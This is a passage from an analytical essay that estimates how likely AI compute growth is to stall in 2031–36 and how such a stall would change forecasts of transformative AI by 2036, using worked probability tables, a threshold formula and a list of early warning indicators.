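| Epoch AI, 2025 | Longer lead times slow investment in compute | In late 2026, compute spending was still tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, 2025 | Growth slows sharply after 2027–29 | Too early to judge |

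Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, but the leading developers partly avoided the slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

The failed warnings are good evidence that analysts underestimate how much investors will spend. Lohn and Musser compared the cost of future training runs with the Apollo programme, which would cost about $450 billion a year today at the same share of the economy. They thought a single model was unlikely to cost even $13 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson. In 2026 the AI industry is spending about twice as much as Apollo would cost, although no single training run comes close.

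The failed warnings are much weaker evidence that growth can continue. Training GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million, so spending on a run could grow a thousandfold and still fit within one large company's budget. AI capital spending is now almost 1 percent of world output, so it can't grow a thousandfold. Epoch AI also reused Carey's method and cited Lohn and Musser, so the warnings' failures should not count as independent tests.

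As a rough starting point, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 23 percent that a stall begins in 2027–31, if each of the 16 years from 2011 to 2026 counts as a year in which growth could have stalled but didn't. This estimate doesn't account for the size of present spending, which makes a stall more likely than it was in most of those years, or for the possibility that growth recovers before 2036.

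### How compute growth depends on AI's success

Edelman's rule of thumb in *AI in 2040* is that investors will put in about ten times what AI earns in a year. Capital spending is now about five times generative AI's revenue, so by this rule investors could double their spending without more revenue. After that, spending could grow only as fast as revenue.

A loss of funding is therefore most likely if AI disappoints customers. In that case, transformative AI was probably further away than people thought, even before compute stalled. If AI succeeds, revenue pays for more chips, and automation could make factories and data centres quicker to build. Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project both allow for AI speeding up hardware research. Halstead thinks this speedup makes it quite unlikely that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive five or more years after an Automated Coder.

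An example with invented numbers separates a stall's effect on when transformative AI arrives from the evidence it gives about how close transformative AI already was. Suppose that transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, and that it has a 60 percent chance of being close and a 40 percent chance of being far off. Compute has a 10 percent chance of stalling if transformative AI is close and a 50 percent chance if it is far off. Each table cell gives the chance that transformative AI arrives in 2031–36, followed by the probability of that combination.

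| | Compute keeps growing | Compute stalls |
|---|---|---|
| AI is close | 60% (probability 54%) | 25% (probability 6%) |
| AI is far off | 10% (probability 20%) | 3% (probability 20%) |

The chance of transformative AI arriving by 2036 would be 46 percent if we learned that compute would keep growing and 8 percent if we learned that it would stall, a difference of 38 points. If an unrelated event such as a war stalled compute whether or not AI was close, the chance would be 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 3, or about 16 percent. If compute kept growing whether or not AI was close, it would be 40 percent. The stall itself therefore accounts for 24 of the 38 points. The other 14 arise because a stall is evidence that AI is not close.

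The cause of a stall therefore matters. Losing Taiwan's factories would slow AI but give little evidence of how close it had been to becoming transformative. A slowdown caused by a chip shortage, with customers still competing for chips, would even be a sign that AI was doing well.

Forecasters can also count the possibility of a stall twice. The overall forecast in this example, about 36 percent, already includes the cases in which AI disappoints and funding stops. Someone who mistook it for the forecast assuming continued growth, and then lowered it to allow for a stall, would end up with too low a probability.

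### How sure a forecaster must be

The timing formula gives the probability of a stall that would bring a forecast below ten percent. Let g be the chance that transformative AI arrives in 2031–36 if compute keeps growing, and d the chance if it stalls, both assuming it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. The probability of a stall must be greater than

(g − m) / (g − d), where m = (0.10 − P(2030)) / (1 − P(2030))

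If P(2030) is 3 percent, g is 40 percent and d is 3 percent, then m is 7.2 percent and a stall must be at least 89 percent likely. The table gives results for other values.

| Chance by 2030 | Chance in 2031–36 with growth | Chance in 2031–36 with a stall | Stall must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 3% | 89% |
| 0% | 40% | 3% | 81% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 94% |
| 3% | 20% | 3% | 75% |
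| 3% | 60% | 3% | 93% |
| 3% | 40% | 0% | 82% |
| 3% | 40% | 8% | impossible |
| 11% | 40% | 3% | impossible |
| 1% | 15% | 1% | 42% |

The last row describes someone who already thinks transformative AI is unlikely, giving it about a 16 percent chance if compute keeps growing. A moderate chance of a stall is enough to bring that person's forecast below ten percent. The other forecasts in the table fall below ten percent only if a stall is at least 75 percent likely.

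The 11 percent is roughly the probability that Lifland's December 2025 forecast gave for superintelligence by the end of 2030. If d is 3 percent, no stall can keep the total below 10 percent once P(2030) is above 7.2 percent.

Other recent forecasts are also near or above that limit, even when heavily discounted because their milestones are narrower than transformative AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent, though its author calls such guesses unstable. If only a quarter of those cases led to transformative AI by the end of 2030, P(2030) would be about 7 percent, and a stall would have to be more than 99 percent likely.

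The assumed 3 percent chance of transformative AI in a stall is also low. In the central example for computing requirements, a forecaster who reached 2031 without transformative AI would still give it a 13 percent chance in the most severe stall. At 13 percent, even a certain stall would not be enough.

### A range for 2031–36

The estimates below are judgements about the average growth of a leading developer's R&D compute over the six years after 2030, assuming transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. Each row of the first table gives the chance that one cause would be enough by itself to hold that average to 1.4 times a year or less.

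| Cause of a stall | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors cut spending and it recovers slowly | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Chip factories or power supply grow more slowly than expected | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| War or blockade removes Taiwan's chip production | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Governments limit the supply of chips | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| At least one of these | 20% | 34% | 51% |

The central figure for investment is slightly below the 23 percent from Laplace's rule. The railway and telecoms booms both ended in cuts deep enough to start a stall, and large AI companies now depend more on outside finance. But AI revenue has kept pace with spending so far. Average growth might also stay above 1.4 times a year despite a short bust, and it would if spending stayed at its 2030 level.

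The second row has a wide range because the central estimate for chip production is only slightly above the level that would mean a stall. However, a leading developer could make up a small shortfall by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The figures for Taiwan and for legal limits are guesses. The total treats the four causes as independent. If they tended to occur together, the chance of at least one would be lower.

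| Average compute growth, 2031–36 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year or more | 6% | 2–12% |
| Slowdown short of a stall (between 1.4 and 3 times) | 60% | 45–70% |
| Stall, with some growth | 31% | 19–46% |
| No growth | 3% | 1–5% |

Compute is unlikely to grow by a factor of 3 or more each year, because that would soon cost several percent of world output. Six years without any growth is also unlikely. Spending would have to fall by about 29 percent every year for that to happen, and even the loss of Taiwan would probably leave the world's compute growing slowly.

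Even the high estimate of about 50 percent for a stall is far below the 89 percent in the first example. But the formula considers only growth and a stall, while the most likely outcome is a slowdown between the two. Suppose P(2030) is 3 percent and the chance of arrival in 2031–36 is 40 percent with fast growth, 25 percent with a slowdown and 3 percent with a stall or no growth. With the central estimates, the forecast for the end of 2036 is about 21 percent. To bring the forecast below ten percent, the chance of arrival with a slowdown would have to be only about 6 percent instead of 25. Anyone defending a forecast below ten percent therefore has to show that an ordinary slowdown would lower the chance of arrival almost as much as a stall.

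### Early signs

Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a stall in 2031 would probably show up in orders and budgets by 2028 or 2029. Several measurements could move the estimate before then:

- *Sales of computing power.* According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter ending in July 2026. If growth stays weak once those sales appear, the recent slowing is probably real.
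- *The largest data centre.* If the record for computing capacity at one site stood for more than a year, construction or funding would have become harder.
- *The length of training runs.* Epoch AI suggests that runs could stop getting longer at about nine months, around 2027. This would slow the largest runs but say little about a stall in R&D compute.
- *Orders for later years.* Firm orders for lithography machines and turbines to be delivered after 2030 would make a stall less likely, and cancellations would make it more likely.

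Chip rental prices help show why growth in compute is slowing. If growth in chip sales slows while rental prices rise, supply is the limit and AI is still in demand. If sales and prices fall together, customers have probably lost interest. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

Technical achievements, such as mathematical proofs, are a weaker sign because compute budgets depend on what customers will pay for, and few customers need new theorems.

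Suppose that in 2028 cloud companies cut their budgets while rental prices fell, and that this is four times as likely if a stall is coming as if it isn't. The central estimate for a stall, including no growth, would then rise from 34 percent to about 67 percent. Suppose instead that revenue kept pace with spending and suppliers received firm orders for the 2030s, and that this is half as likely if a stall is coming as if it isn't. The estimate would then fall from 34 percent to about 20 percent.
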